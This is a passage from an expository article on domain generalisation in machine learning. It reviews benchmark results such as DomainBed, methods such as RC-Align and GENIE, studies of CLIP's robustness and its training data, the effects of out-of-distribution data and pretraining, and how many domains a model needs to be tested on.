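| Office-Home (everyday objects) | 67.5 | 68.6 | 66.6 | 66.9 | 67.1 |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife cameras) | 47.2 | 46.4 | 47.9 | 47.0 | 52.7 |
| DomainNet (many objects and styles) | 41.2 | 41.8 | 35.7 | 33.7 | 41.6 |
| Colored MNIST (coloured digits) | 52.0 | 51.7 | 51.8 | 52.0 | 58.5 |
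| Average of all seven datasets | 67.0 | 67.2 | 66.0 | 65.5 | 68.9 |

No method beat ERM's average by more than one point, however the settings were chosen. Some did much worse than ERM on particular datasets. Group DRO scored 7.5 points lower on DomainNet, possibly because one hard domain dominated training, though the scores alone can't confirm that.

ERM also beat the best published result on all four datasets where Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared them. On PACS, for example, it scored 85.7% against 84.5%. They credit a larger network, strong augmentation and careful tuning, which are all part of model design, and on one dataset the use of more training images. DomainBed shows that special objectives for domain generalisation added little once the ordinary design was good, but it is poor evidence that design doesn't matter.

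Choosing ERM's settings with target labels (last column) raised its accuracy on Terra Incognita by 5.5 points, while MMD, another alignment method and the best of the methods with source-chosen settings, gained 2.1. A large reported gain could therefore come entirely from tuning the new method on the target and its ERM baseline on the source.

Colored MNIST shows why settings are hard to choose. With settings chosen on target data, IRM reached 70.2% accuracy against ERM's 58.5%, the largest improvement for any objective in the study. With settings chosen on source data, both reached about 52%. As the earlier digit example showed, a model that uses colour is right on 85% of held-out source examples and one that uses shape on only 75%, so source validation wrongly picks the colour model. A team without target labels would therefore reject the better model even when IRM finds it.

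Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also tried leaving out each training domain in turn and choosing the settings that did best on the domain left out. This lowered ERM's average accuracy from 67.0% to 63.8%, mostly because of Colored MNIST, even though it seems closer to the real task. They concluded that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete.

### Two benchmarks from 2026

DomainBed had no models trained on the target, so its scores can't show how much removable error was left. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes such models. The researchers compared nine methods, again including ERM, on tasks that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. They used the same data splits and networks for every method, and tried each method with its default settings and ten random alternatives. They chose among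 these settings using source data, and trained 7,402 networks in total.

The table uses the models trained on target data to estimate the reference model. The last column divides the best special method's gain over ERM by the gap between ERM and the target-trained model.

| Task | ERM (%) | Best special method (%) | Trained on the target (%) | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in a new kitchen (video and sound) | 59.8 | 64.9 | 71.1 | 45% |
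| Actions by humans, animals or cartoons (video and sound) | 68.9 | 71.0 | 92.8 | 8% |
| Motor faults at a new speed (vibration and sound) | 69.9 | 78.2 | 99.9 | 28% |
| Sentiment in a new set of videos (video, sound and text) | 65.6 | 66.6 | 75.2 | 10% |

Dong and colleagues call the gains marginal, which is fair for the second and fourth rows but not for the other two. An extra 8.3 points in fault diagnosis would matter to a factory, though accuracy would still be far below the 99.9% that labelled recordings at the new speed would allow. At the hardest speed, ERM's accuracy was 42% and the best method's was 51%.

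The shares are probably too high, because each row reports the method that scored best on the target. MBCD, which trains the parts of a network that handle different inputs to learn from one another, was best on the kitchen data but came last on the motor data, slightly below ERM. MOOSA, which adds training tasks such as reassembling shuffled inputs to the ordinary task, would have been a safer choice. It beat ERM in all four rows and closed 35% of the gap on the kitchen data.

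Even that result depended on the network. When Dong and colleagues replaced the video and sound encoders with transformers, MOOSA did worse than ERM on both action tasks, and the best gain in the kitchens fell from 5.1 points to 0.7. This isn't a pure test of architecture, because encoders trained on other data also add new information, but ERM and the special methods used the same encoders.

On the task with humans, animals and cartoons, ERM averaged 68.9% accuracy over three random seeds, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points, and MOOSA averaged 71.0%, with a standard deviation of 1.3. The two-point gain is about the size of the variation between runs. But MOOSA ranked above ERM with every seed, so the gain is probably real, though small.

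*Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (Napoli and Borin, 2026) tests whether combinations of design changes do better than single ones. The models use a phone's motion sensors to tell whether its owner is walking, running, sitting, standing or climbing stairs. Napoli and Borin tested them on either a new dataset or a new position of the phone on the body. For each of four kinds of network, they tried every combination of 13 training objectives, five ways of setting the starting weights and four versions of the architecture. Including all the settings and random seeds, they ran 410,400 experiments.

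Changing only the objective achieved almost nothing. No alternative beat empirical risk minimization (ERM) by a statistically significant margin for either kind of shift. The best alternative on new datasets was ERM++, which is ERM with a more careful training schedule and weight averaging, and its gain of 0.8 points could be due to chance. Across all the settings tested, 53% of ERM++ runs beat plain ERM.

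Changing the architecture produced the clearest gain of any single change. Dynamic domain generalisation (DDG) builds the network's filters for each input by blending learned templates. It raised accuracy on new datasets by 1.4 points on average. For the one transformer in the study, it raised accuracy by 5.7 points on new datasets and 6.5 points on new phone positions.

Combining methods did better still. ERM++ with DDG reached 70.5% on new datasets, a gain of 2.9 points over plain ERM. Adding starting weights learned from the source recordings without using labels gave 52.5% on new positions, a gain of 4.9 points. Both count as model design because neither used outside data.

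But Napoli and Borin ranked 260 combinations by their accuracy on the target, and because the scores are noisy, the highest is probably partly luck. Luck may also explain part of their finding that some changes help only together. For one network on new positions, three changes that each lowered accuracy slightly on their own raised it by 5.8 points together, but they picked out that combination because its joint score was high. DDG's contribution seems less likely to be luck, because all ten of the best combinations for new datasets include it.

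Their last test was about when to stop training. They saved 100 versions of each network, one every 100 steps, and compared the version chosen by source accuracy with the one that did best on the target. For the best combinations of all three kinds of change, the versions chosen by source accuracy beat plain ERM by 2.3 points on new datasets, and the versions that did best on the target beat it by 4.3. On new positions, the gains were 2.0 and 7.6 points. Choosing by source accuracy therefore achieved 53% of the possible gain on new datasets and 26% on new positions.

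The remainder is an upper limit, since the best score among 100 versions on a test set is partly due to luck. Even so, the result agrees with those from DomainBed. Better models can be trained on the source data, but the team has no way to recognise them. A few labelled target examples might be enough for that, but then the gain would come partly from new data.

### Why source and target accuracy rise together

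Miller found, as described earlier, that the source and target accuracy of different models usually lie close to a straight line. A model's source accuracy therefore predicts its target accuracy quite well, even when the models differ in architecture, size and training method. Most design changes move a model along this line, and few raise its target accuracy above what the line predicts.

Suppose that the line for some shift is

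$$\text{target accuracy} = 1.2 \times \text{source accuracy} - 30$$

with both in percent. A model with 80% on the source gets 66% on the target, and one with 90% gets 78%. The better model gains 12 points on the target, but its inflation only falls from 14 points to 12. Even a model with perfect source accuracy would be wrong on 10% of target cases if the line held that far.

A model's effective robustness is how far its target accuracy exceeds what the line predicts from its source accuracy. If a model on the line has 80% source accuracy and 66% target accuracy, a method that raises its target accuracy to 72% without changing its source accuracy gives it an effective robustness of six points. A bigger network that reaches 90% source accuracy but stays on the line has an effective robustness of zero.

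That verdict is too harsh for a team that only cares about errors on the target. If the reference model in this example reaches 90% on the target, the bigger network has cut the target excess error from 24 points to 12, removing half of the removable error, even though the gap between source and target accuracy has hardly changed. The DomainBed results are best read the same way. Larger networks, augmentation and tuning improved results on new domains, while special training objectives mostly didn't.

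The line describes the models tested so far, and a new model need not fall on it. The pattern is also far from universal. In the digit example the line would slope downwards, since the model with 85% accuracy on the source has 10% on the target and the one with 75% on the source keeps its 75%. In Liu and colleagues' traffic data, there was almost no relation between source and target performance. Napoli and Borin's saved networks show that the line can also be a poor guide within a single training run.

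Nor does a tight line mean that better design will eventually remove the excess, as LeJeune and colleagues' linear model showed.

### Newer methods that report gains

The strongest recent claims for model design on the DomainBed datasets come from two methods that work quite differently. Both start from the same pretrained ResNet-50 as DomainBed, and both groups say they chose settings using only source data.

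Yeom and colleagues align features class by class, so that the features of dogs in one domain match those of dogs in another even if dogs are more common in one of them. Their method, RC-Align, repeatedly treats one training domain as the target. It takes a training step on the other domains, measures the error on the one left out, and adjusts the network so that such steps reduce that error. It also blends examples inside the network.

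On four of the DomainBed datasets, RC-Align averages 73.0% accuracy, compared with 68.9% for ERM and 72.6% for the best earlier method in the paper's table. It beats ERM by 2.0 points on PACS and 6.5 on Terra Incognita. RC-Align takes about 1.45 times as long to train.

Their ERM scores are identical to DomainBed's published ones, so they appear to have copied the baseline rather than retuning it with as much effort as their own method. In the same table, SWAD, a 2021 weight-averaging method, scores 72.0%. Weight averaging, which needs no domain labels, could therefore provide about three quarters of the reported gain.

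A breakdown on one dataset, VLCS, has the same weakness. ERM scores 77.5%, which again matches the published figure. Adding the alignment penalty raises the score to 79.6%, and the full method reaches 81.0%. Blending and the rehearsal on left-out domains account for the last 1.4 points. That comparison is fairer because Yeom and colleagues ran both versions themselves.

Cho, Kim and Kim (2025), in *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization*, change the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates. They measure how much a single training step lowers the loss on new data relative to how much it lowers the loss on the training data. Their optimiser, GENIE, rescales each parameter's update so that all parameters contribute equally to this ratio. It estimates the scale from the size and noise of recent gradients.

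GENIE averages 66.9% over five datasets, against 63.3% for Adam, the usual optimiser. Cho and colleagues report this gain of 3.6 percentage points as a 5.69% improvement, measured relative to Adam's score.

The baseline is again the weak part of the comparison. Most of the scores for rival methods come from an earlier paper. On Office-Home, that paper gives Adam 67.6%, whereas a separate table by Cho and colleagues gives it 63.6% after 5,000 steps. This 4-point difference is larger than the average gain Cho and colleagues report for GENIE. GENIE's lead over Adam also varies with training time. On PACS, it is 4.2 points after 5,000 steps, 1.0 after 10,000 and 2.4 after 15,000.

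The ERM++ paper reports that better tuning made ERM outperform all recent methods on DomainBed at the time. The RC-Align and GENIE experiments did not include an ERM baseline tuned as thoroughly, so both methods' gains over ERM could shrink with equal tuning.

On Terra Incognita, RC-Align reaches 52.6% and GENIE 52.0%. Plain ERM reached 52.7% on the same dataset in DomainBed's first release, when its settings were chosen on the target domain. The splits and searches differ, so the match may be a coincidence. It may instead mean that the new methods make it easier to find a good model without target labels, but don't produce models that ERM couldn't. That would still be a useful gain from model design.

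### When the best prediction depends on the domain

All the methods described so far give the same answer for an input regardless of its domain. Under conditional shift, the right answer can depend on the domain, so a model that has some information about the domain can do better than any model that has none. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (Zhu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) proves a lower bound on this advantage.

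Let M be some information about the domain, such as the age of the person who labelled a sentence. A pooled model predicts from X alone and a domain-informed model from X and M. The theorem has two conditions. First, for every x and m, the most likely label is more probable than the runner-up by at least γ. Second, if someone takes a random input and draws two values of M independently from those that occur with it, the best predictions for the two differ with probability at least ε. Then

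$$R^*_{\text{pooled}} - R^*_{\text{informed}} \;\ge\; \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon}{2}$$

where each R* is the lowest error that any model of that kind can reach.

*Proof.* When the best predictions for the two values of M differ, the pooled model's single answer disagrees with at least one of them. The two draws have the same distribution, so the pooled model must disagree with the informed one at least ε/2 of the time. Each disagreement lowers its chance of being right by at least γ. ∎

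The earlier example of people who look identical on the recorded inputs fits these conditions. In that group, 46% had jobs in West Virginia and 55% in Maryland. If half the cases come from each state and M is the state, then γ is 0.08 and ε is 0.5. The theorem therefore guarantees a gain of two points, and the actual gain is four. A pooled model predicts a job for everyone and is wrong 49.5% of the time, while an informed model predicts a job only for those in Maryland and is wrong 45.5% of the time.

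The theorem compares the best possible models, so a trained one may not achieve the gain. It also assumes that the new domain comes from the same population of domains as the training ones. The name of a state that never appeared in training is of no use to the model, but that state's income limit for food stamps might be very useful.

If one classifier is best in every domain, ε is zero and M can't help a model that is flexible enough. Zhu and colleagues argue that this is true of most image benchmarks, since a dog has the same label in a photograph or a sketch, and that this is why pooled ERM has been so hard to beat. On PACS, they gave the classifier a short description of each picture's style. This added 1.4 points with a small pretrained DINOv2 network, 0.2 with a large one, and nothing with a large CLIP network.

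Researchers expected larger gains where people disagree about labels. In one dataset, annotators rated the sentiment of sentences on a five-point scale and often gave the same sentence different ratings. Empirical risk minimization (ERM) on the pooled data was right 49.1% of the time. IRM, group DRO and CORAL, which use domain labels in training but not in prediction, scored between 48.1% and 49.1%. Adding each annotator's demographic profile to the input text raised accuracy to 90.5%.

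That is an unusually large gain from facts such as age and where someone grew up, and it needs replication. D3G, an earlier method that also used the profiles, reached only 54.2%. The gain was much smaller on Amazon reviews, where the extra information was 20 other reviews by the same person. Accuracy rose from 72.2% to 73.4%, a gain of 1.2 points, while the spread of the pooled model's score was 1.1 points.

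Using the annotators' profiles is a design change if the profiles were already in the records, but it is data collection if someone has to ask each new annotator for their age. The theorem therefore supports recording more about each domain at least as much as it supports a new training method.

When no description of the target domain exists, unlabelled inputs from that domain may partly replace one. In *Chaos Is a LADDER*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a separate classifier for each source domain and summarise each domain's style, such as the habitat in wildlife photographs. At prediction time they measure the distance $d_e$ between the target's style and that of each source domain e. They then average the outputs of the classifiers for the K nearest domains, with weights proportional to $\exp(-d_e/\tau)$, where τ controls how sharply the weights favour the closest domain. They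 report gains on satellite and wildlife images.

The method assumes that domains with a similar style have similar rules. Two states with similar populations but different rules for food stamps would violate this assumption. The method also needs source domains that resemble the target. Jiang and colleagues prove an error bound with one term proportional to $(K/E)^{1/m}$, where E is the number of source domains and m is the number of dimensions in which styles vary. If styles vary in four dimensions and K stays fixed, halving that term takes 16 times as many source domains.

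## What more and different data have achieved

A method that borrows from similar domains, like that of Jiang and colleagues, needs many source domains, which no change to the model can supply. Collecting data can lower target error in four ways. More examples of the same kind, such as a larger sample of West Virginians, make the model's estimates less noisy. Wider coverage, such as records from many states, makes it more likely that the source includes every kind of person the model will be applied to. Data from near the target, such as records from Maryland itself, show how Y relates to X where people will use the model. Pretraining adds what a network has learned from other data.

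A large web collection usually does all four at once, so its success doesn't tell a team which of them to pay for.

### Tracing CLIP's robustness to its images

CLIP, a model from OpenAI, was an early success of web-scale training. Its image network and text network train together on 400 million captioned images until each image's features are closer to those of its own caption than to those of other captions. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with short descriptions such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest. Most models trained on ImageNet lose about 12 points of accuracy on the replica test set ImageNet-v2, whereas CLIP models lose about 6, an improvement that years of research on training methods had not achieved.

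Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested five possible explanations for CLIP's robustness: the number of training images, their distribution, the captions used in training, the descriptions used in testing, and the contrastive loss that matches images to captions. Taori and colleagues, and later Miller, had already ruled out the number of images by training on random subsets of a training set, which changed accuracy but not effective robustness (the target accuracy above what the usual line predicts).

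To test whether captions made CLIP robust, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet pictures. They trained CLIP on the pictures with this text and an ordinary classifier on the same pictures with class labels. The CLIP models fell roughly on the same line as other ImageNet models, so the captions added no robustness. They also trained a network on 15 million captioned pictures without using a language model, taking class labels from simple word matches in the captions, and it did about as well as CLIP. The test descriptions and the loss also mattered little, which left the distribution of the training images as the main cause of CLIP's robustness.

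Even with the best caption format, the CLIP models trained on ImageNet pictures reached only 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet, so the conclusion relies on the line continuing to much higher accuracies. The experiments also don't identify which property of the images helped. CLIP might have learned from varied photographs to recognise objects in any style, or its training set might simply have included sketches and paintings.

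### Whether web-scale models extrapolate

*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) separated these two possibilities. The researchers started with LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, which holds about 200 million pictures after near-duplicates are removed. They trained classifiers on hand-labelled examples to tell photographs from renditions, such as sketches, paintings and graphics, and kept only the pictures classified with high confidence. This left 57 million photographs and 16 million renditions. By the same strict standard, at least 7.9% of the LAION pictures are renditions, compared with 0.4% of ImageNet.

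They then trained CLIP from scratch on datasets of equal size and tested it on benchmarks from which they had removed images of the wrong type.

| Training set (57 million images) | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million photographs replaced with renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Training on photographs alone more than halved accuracy on renditions without lowering it on photographs. On most rendition test sets, the photo-only model had about 0.4 times the accuracy of the model trained on random web images, and this ratio hardly changed between 4 million and 57 million training images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that CLIP trained on one domain generalises about as well as ImageNet-trained models. The filter had also discarded many ambiguous pictures, but their absence does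 not explain the drop, because adding renditions alone restored the accuracy (second row of the table).

In earlier work, Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed training images that closely resembled test images, and CLIP still generalised well. However, at least 6.4% of the remaining images were renditions, which checking for copies of the test images would have missed.

Photographs teach a model something about renditions. An accuracy of 17.8% is well above chance, and models trained on more photographs needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy. The photo-only model was also as robust as the others on new kinds of photograph. Wide coverage therefore seems to help a model within a style it has trained on, but handling a new style seems to depend mostly on having examples of it.

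In *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget*, Feuer, Joshi and colleagues (2023) ran a related test with new classes instead of new styles. They trained a CLIP-like model on 10 million pictures after removing every one whose caption contained the name of an ImageNet class. The model classified 33% of pictures correctly among 100 varied classes, but 3% among 100 breeds of dog. A model trained on 15 million pictures without this filter scored 74% and 9%. The filtered model could tell broadly different classes apart without having seen their names in captions, though its training data probably still included some pictures of those classes under other captions.

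These experiments all use images, so CLIP's trouble with sketches isn't evidence that language models can't extrapolate. A comparable test of a language model would remove a whole kind of text from its training set, such as every legal document, and retrain the model on an equal amount of the remaining text. Success on problems that nobody has solved before doesn't show how a language model would handle a kind of text missing from its training set, because a new problem can still involve familiar language and methods.

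### More images on a limited budget

In *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models*, Feuer, Joshi and Hegde (2022) compared more than 200 image classifiers. They called a model robust if it was accurate on ImageNet and kept at least 90% of that accuracy on shifted images. Every robust model had trained on more than 400 million captioned images, which suggested that robustness might require more data than most teams can collect. But these models also differed from the rest in size and training time, so the comparison couldn't isolate the cause.

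Feuer and colleagues (2023) varied the data directly. They measured average robustness, a model's mean accuracy over four shifted versions of ImageNet: the replica test set, sketches, other renditions, and photographs chosen because an earlier network got them wrong. Because this is a measure of target accuracy, a model can improve on it without narrowing the gap between source and target. They trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch and tested them on 100 classes. One unit of data is about 120,000 images.

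| Training images | Amount of data | Source accuracy | Average robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet pictures of the 100 classes | 1× | 0.870 | 0.424 |
| The same, plus OpenImages pictures | 2× | 0.904 | 0.511 |
| The same, plus LAION pictures | 4× | 0.901 | 0.570 |
| All 1,000 ImageNet classes | 10× | 0.956 | 0.505 |
| Mixed sources, 100 classes | 10× | 0.908 | 0.655 |
| Mixed sources, with more Flickr pictures | 20× | 0.927 | 0.702 |

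With mixed sources, average robustness rose from 0.42 to 0.66 at ten times the data and to 0.70 at twenty times. The gap between source accuracy and average robustness fell from 45 points to 23. The gains shrank from nine points for the first doubling of the data to five for the last. The network trained on 2.4 million images was about as robust as a CLIP network of the same type trained on 400 million.

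Not all of this can be credited to quantity, because each larger set also drew on different sources. In the two rows at 10×, mixed sources reached 0.655 and ImageNet 0.505. That gap doesn't establish that coverage matters more than quantity, because most of the extra ImageNet pictures are of other classes, so that model had far fewer pictures of the 100 classes in the test. The web sources probably also contain sketches and paintings, which make up two of the four test sets. More examples, wider coverage and data from near the target may all have contributed, and the experiment can't separate them.

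Feuer and colleagues also found that model design has a large effect. Among networks trained only on ImageNet's 1.2 million images, VGG-16, an architecture from 2014, classified 25% of sketches correctly, and VOLO, from 2021, classified 55% correctly. They conclude that changing the architecture helped more than adding data did. The two networks also differ in training recipe, so the gain reflects model design as a whole. It is still strong evidence that better model design can make an image classifier more robust without new data.

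### Old and new materials

In materials science, distribution shift can occur between releases of the same database. In *On the redundancy in large material datasets*, Li, Persaud and colleagues (2023) trained models on older releases of three databases of material properties calculated from quantum mechanics, then tested them on the materials added in newer releases. The error on new materials was between 1.1 and 7.3 times the error on held-out materials from the old release. The ratio was highest for a neural network that predicted formation energy, the energy change when a compound forms from its elements, in the Materials Project database.

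Li and colleagues then shrank the training sets with an algorithm that repeatedly trains a model on 80% of the data, predicts the other 20%, and discards the materials it predicts best. This removes common types of material and keeps unusual ones. Depending on the database, they could discard 70% to 95% of the old release before the error on new materials rose by 10%.

Li and colleagues also pruned the 2021 release of the Materials Project heavily and compared training on what remained with training on ten times as much data from the 2018 release. The smaller, newer set gave a far lower error on 2021 materials and about the same error on 2018 materials. They conclude that the information in a dataset matters more than its volume. But the small training set and the 2021 test materials came from the same release, so the result is at least as much evidence for the value of target data. It also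 doesn't show that fewer calculations would have been enough, because the pruning algorithm needs the label of every material before it can discard any. The next section covers the harder problem of choosing materials before labelling them.

Gaps in the old data don't explain all of the lost accuracy either. On a map of the materials' features, the new Materials Project entries largely overlap the old ones, and some of the largest errors are in regions that the old data covered well. The features may leave out something that affects the energy, or the models may have fitted those regions badly.

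*Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (2024) presents over 700 tests on materials whose chemistry or crystal symmetry is absent from the training data. In most tests, the materials still lay in regions that the training data covered well, so a model only had to interpolate. In the tests with high error, the materials lay mainly outside those regions, and larger training sets and longer training helped little or did harm. A benchmark made up mostly of easy tests would therefore exaggerate the value of collecting more of the same data.

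*From Autonomous Knowledge Generation to Generalizable Property Prediction* (2026) follows a growing database of electro-optic materials, whose optical properties change in an electric field. When one compound, barium titanate, dominated the database, the model beat a simple baseline on one of four held-out materials. With the latest version, it did so on nine of thirteen. An intermediate version had more records than the latest but fewer materials, and its model beat the baseline on fewer of them. This is weak evidence that the range of materials matters more than the number of records, because the number of test materials grew along with the database and the quality of the records may also have changed.

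### When extra data raise the error

Data from another distribution can increase error on the target distribution even if every label is correct. De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues (2023) show in *The Value of Out-of-Distribution Data* that a small amount of such data can reduce this error, while a large amount of the same kind can increase it.

The simplest example has two equally common classes and one measurement. In the target distribution, the measurement is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and a mean of −1 for one class and +1 for the other. The best rule puts the threshold at 0 and is wrong 15.9% of the time. Fisher's linear discriminant, a standard classifier, puts the threshold halfway between the two class averages in the training data.

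Now a team that has n target examples adds m examples from a source in which every measurement is higher by Δ. It trains on all of them without distinguishing between the two groups. The threshold then has an average b and a variance v, where

$$b = \frac{m\Delta}{n+m}, \qquad v = \frac{1}{n+m}$$

and the expected target error is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\Phi\!\left(\frac{b-1}{\sqrt{1+v}}\right) + \Phi\!\left(\frac{-b-1}{\sqrt{1+v}}\right)\right]$$

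Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The table gives the results for four target examples and a shift of 0.6.

| Shifted examples added | Average threshold | Variance of threshold | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 18.6% |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 18.1% |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 18.2% |
| 10 | 0.43 | 0.07 | 18.7% |
| 40 | 0.55 | 0.02 | 19.5% |
| Unlimited | 0.60 | 0 | 20.0% |

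With only four examples, the threshold depends heavily on chance. Adding a few shifted examples reduces this noise more than it biases the threshold. As more are added, each removes less noise, and the threshold moves towards 0.6, which is correct for the source but not for the target.

Shifted examples help less when there is more target data. With 40 target examples the error is 16.2%, and adding 40 shifted ones raises it to 17.1%.

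The harm also depends on the training method. If the team knows which examples are shifted, it can give them less weight. With four target examples and unlimited shifted ones, pooling the data gives an error of 20.0%. Giving the shifted group 40% of the total weight lowers the error to 17.5%, which is better than any row in the table.

De Silva and colleagues found similar curves for neural networks. When they added rotated pictures to a small set of upright birds and cats, small rotations lowered the error throughout, while larger ones lowered it at first and then raised it. In another test, with pictures of ships and trucks as the extra data, augmentation, pretraining and tuning on target examples all failed to stop the error from rising. Weighting helped, but it required knowing which pictures were shifted and having target examples to tune the weights. By contrast, adding ImageNet pictures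 to a training set for CIFAR-10 lowered the error steadily, though more slowly than adding CIFAR-10 pictures did.

Several domains together can still leave the target uncovered. The convex hull of a set of training domains contains every distribution that a team could make by mixing them. If the target is such a mixture, with shares $\alpha_i$, its error is exactly $\sum_i \alpha_i R_i(f)$, so a model that improves in every training domain must improve on the target. Outside the hull, there is no such guarantee. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Mixture Data for Training Cannot Ensure Out-of-distribution Generalization*, give an upper bound for that case:

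$$R_Q(f) \le \sum_i \alpha_i R_i(f) + \delta + \epsilon + \text{(difference in labelling)}$$

Here δ is the distance from the target to the nearest mixture of the training domains, and ε is the largest distance between any two such mixtures. More examples from the same domains can lower the first term but don't change the others. The error could therefore stay high, but an upper bound doesn't prove that it will.

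Zhang, Luo and colleagues trained networks on pictures of birds and cats at rotations of 0° and 60°. More data lowered the error on pictures with small unseen rotations, but with large ones the error fell and then rose. No mixture of pictures at 0° and 60° contains one at 30°, so success at 30° comes from the network's ability to interpolate. Their definition allows for this by counting a target as familiar if it is close enough to some mixture, but a team would still need to know what counts as close for its network.

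Mixing sources can also dilute a good one. *Quality Not Quantity* compares six web sources of training data for CLIP and finds that none is best on every shift. According to Mayilvahanan and colleagues, the study also found that a mixture's effective robustness lies between those of its sources. A team that knows its target distribution may therefore do better with the single source that suits it, and mixing makes more sense when the target is unknown.

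### What pretraining can supply

A team that starts from pretrained weights still trains on its own source sample, with any biases it contains. In *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024) conclude that pretraining helps a model extrapolate but does not correct those biases.

Their argument starts with logistic regression. Suppose a model has two inputs and the second is 0 in every source example. The second weight then has no effect on the training loss, so gradient descent never changes it, and the final model keeps whatever value it started with. In general, if the source inputs fill only some directions and the loss has a minimum, training with a suitable learning rate leads to

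$$\hat{w} = w^*_P + \text{proj}_{\perp}\, w_{\text{init}}$$

The first term depends only on the source data. The second is the part of the starting weights that lies in directions missing from the source data. Pretraining can therefore change predictions only for inputs that vary in those directions. In the two-label argument, the pretrained weights provide outside evidence about which labelling is true in the unseen region. That evidence can be wrong if the pretraining data followed a different rule.

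This theorem doesn't necessarily hold for deep networks, so Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the idea on four shifts made from ImageNet. In two of them, the target contained nothing new. One had a colour tint that correlated with the label in the source but not in the target, and the other changed how common each class was. Pretrained networks had almost no effective robustness to either. In the other two shifts, the target had tints or upside-down pictures that never occurred in the source, and pretraining helped substantially.

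They also compared 55 pretrained models, all fine-tuned on ImageNet, with 78 models trained from scratch. Some of the pretrained models were far more robust on sketches. On ImageNet-v2, which closely resembles ImageNet, none of them had an effective robustness above 1.8 points, although the largest had a billion parameters and was trained on two billion captioned images. CLIP's smaller drop in accuracy on ImageNet-v2 came from models that classified pictures without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning probably brings back the biases of the source sample, and other researchers have found that it can reduce CLIP's robustness.

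Like a larger network, pretraining can still lower the target error without adding any effective robustness.

When a bias in the data causes the error, a small set of well-chosen examples can help more than a large biased set. As described earlier, the celebrity portraits in CelebA lead models to associate blond hair with women. Cohen-Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained model on just 64 portraits, selected to remove this bias, and it was more robust than a model fine-tuned on all of CelebA. The 64 portraits were not diverse, but the model had already seen varied images in pretraining. This result is especially useful for teams with little money, provided someone has identified the bias.

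Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) studied what kind of pretraining data works best in *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*. They pretrained networks on various sets of pictures, fine-tuned them on 129,000 wildlife photographs, and tested them on photographs from new cameras. The number of pretraining pictures mattered most. Pretraining on 25,000 pictures gave a clear gain in effective robustness over training from scratch, while 5,000 gave almost none.

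The content of the pretraining pictures had surprisingly little effect on robustness. Pretraining on ImageNet's objects made the networks as robust as pretraining on its animals, even though the final task was to recognise animals. For a fixed total number of pictures, robustness was the same whether they came from many classes or few.

The wildlife experiment uses its large dataset differently from the work on CLIP, so its result doesn't necessarily contradict the finding there that effective robustness depended on the distribution of the data and not its quantity. CLIP classifies pictures directly from what it learned on the web, so it matters whether the web images include sketches. In the wildlife task, pretraining only provides a starting point, and the network still learns to tell the animals apart from the 129,000 photographs. The wildlife result comes mainly from one task, so it may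 not hold where the target looks nothing like the pretraining images or the wildlife photographs.

### What synthetic data can supply

Synthetic pictures from a generator trained only on the source sample contain no new observations, so they count as model design, like mirrored photographs, and the design limit applies to them. If the source includes nobody over 25, a generator can still produce records of 50-year-olds, but the source contains no information about how many real 50-year-olds have jobs.

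Such pictures can still help a model make better use of the data it has. In *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data*, Kua and Song (2026) trained four kinds of generator and four kinds of classifier on six image datasets, with each generator learning only from the classifier's own training set. Synthetic pictures raised accuracy in some cases and lowered it in others. They tended to help most when they were hard to distinguish from real ones and when the classifier trained on real pictures alone had room to improve. The gain cannot exceed that classifier's excess error, which is the gap between its error and the lowest error its kind of classifier can reach with any training set.

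Ordinary augmentation, such as cropping and shifting real pictures, achieved most of the largest gains with the same number of training steps. The test pictures came from the same distribution as the training pictures, so these experiments measure the value of synthetic data without a shift. They give little reason to expect that a generator trained on source data will close the gap to a different target distribution.

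A generator pretrained on web images can supply images that the source sample lacks, such as a familiar animal at night or in snow. Much of the benefit then comes from the images the generator was trained on. Kua and Song cite earlier studies in which real images retrieved from a generator's pretraining data worked at least as well as its synthetic ones. A team with access to that data could therefore search it for images that resemble its target before generating any.

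The realism of synthetic data also matters in pretraining. Ramanujan and colleagues found that pretraining on computer-generated fractals, which aren't based on photographs, made networks somewhat more robust than training from scratch. Natural-looking pictures did much better, even against ten times as many fractals, and pictures from Stable Diffusion, a generator trained on web images, helped to close the gap. But a generated picture of a deer takes its label from the prompt, whether or not the animal looks like the deer at a new camera, and checking the resemblance requires labelled photographs from that camera.

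## Deciding which data to collect

A team that needs labelled photographs from new cameras has to decide how many cameras to use, which ones, and how many photographs to label from each. If the team doesn't yet know where the model will be used, the number of domains in the training data matters most. If it does know, it can calculate how much each extra record would improve the model's performance there.

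### How many domains a model needs

Suppose a team tests its trained model at hospitals chosen at random from all those that might use it. A model that fails at 10% of hospitals passes at all n of the chosen ones with probability $0.9^n$, which drops below 5% at n = 29. The team therefore needs 29 passes in a row to be 95% confident that the model fails at fewer than 10% of hospitals.

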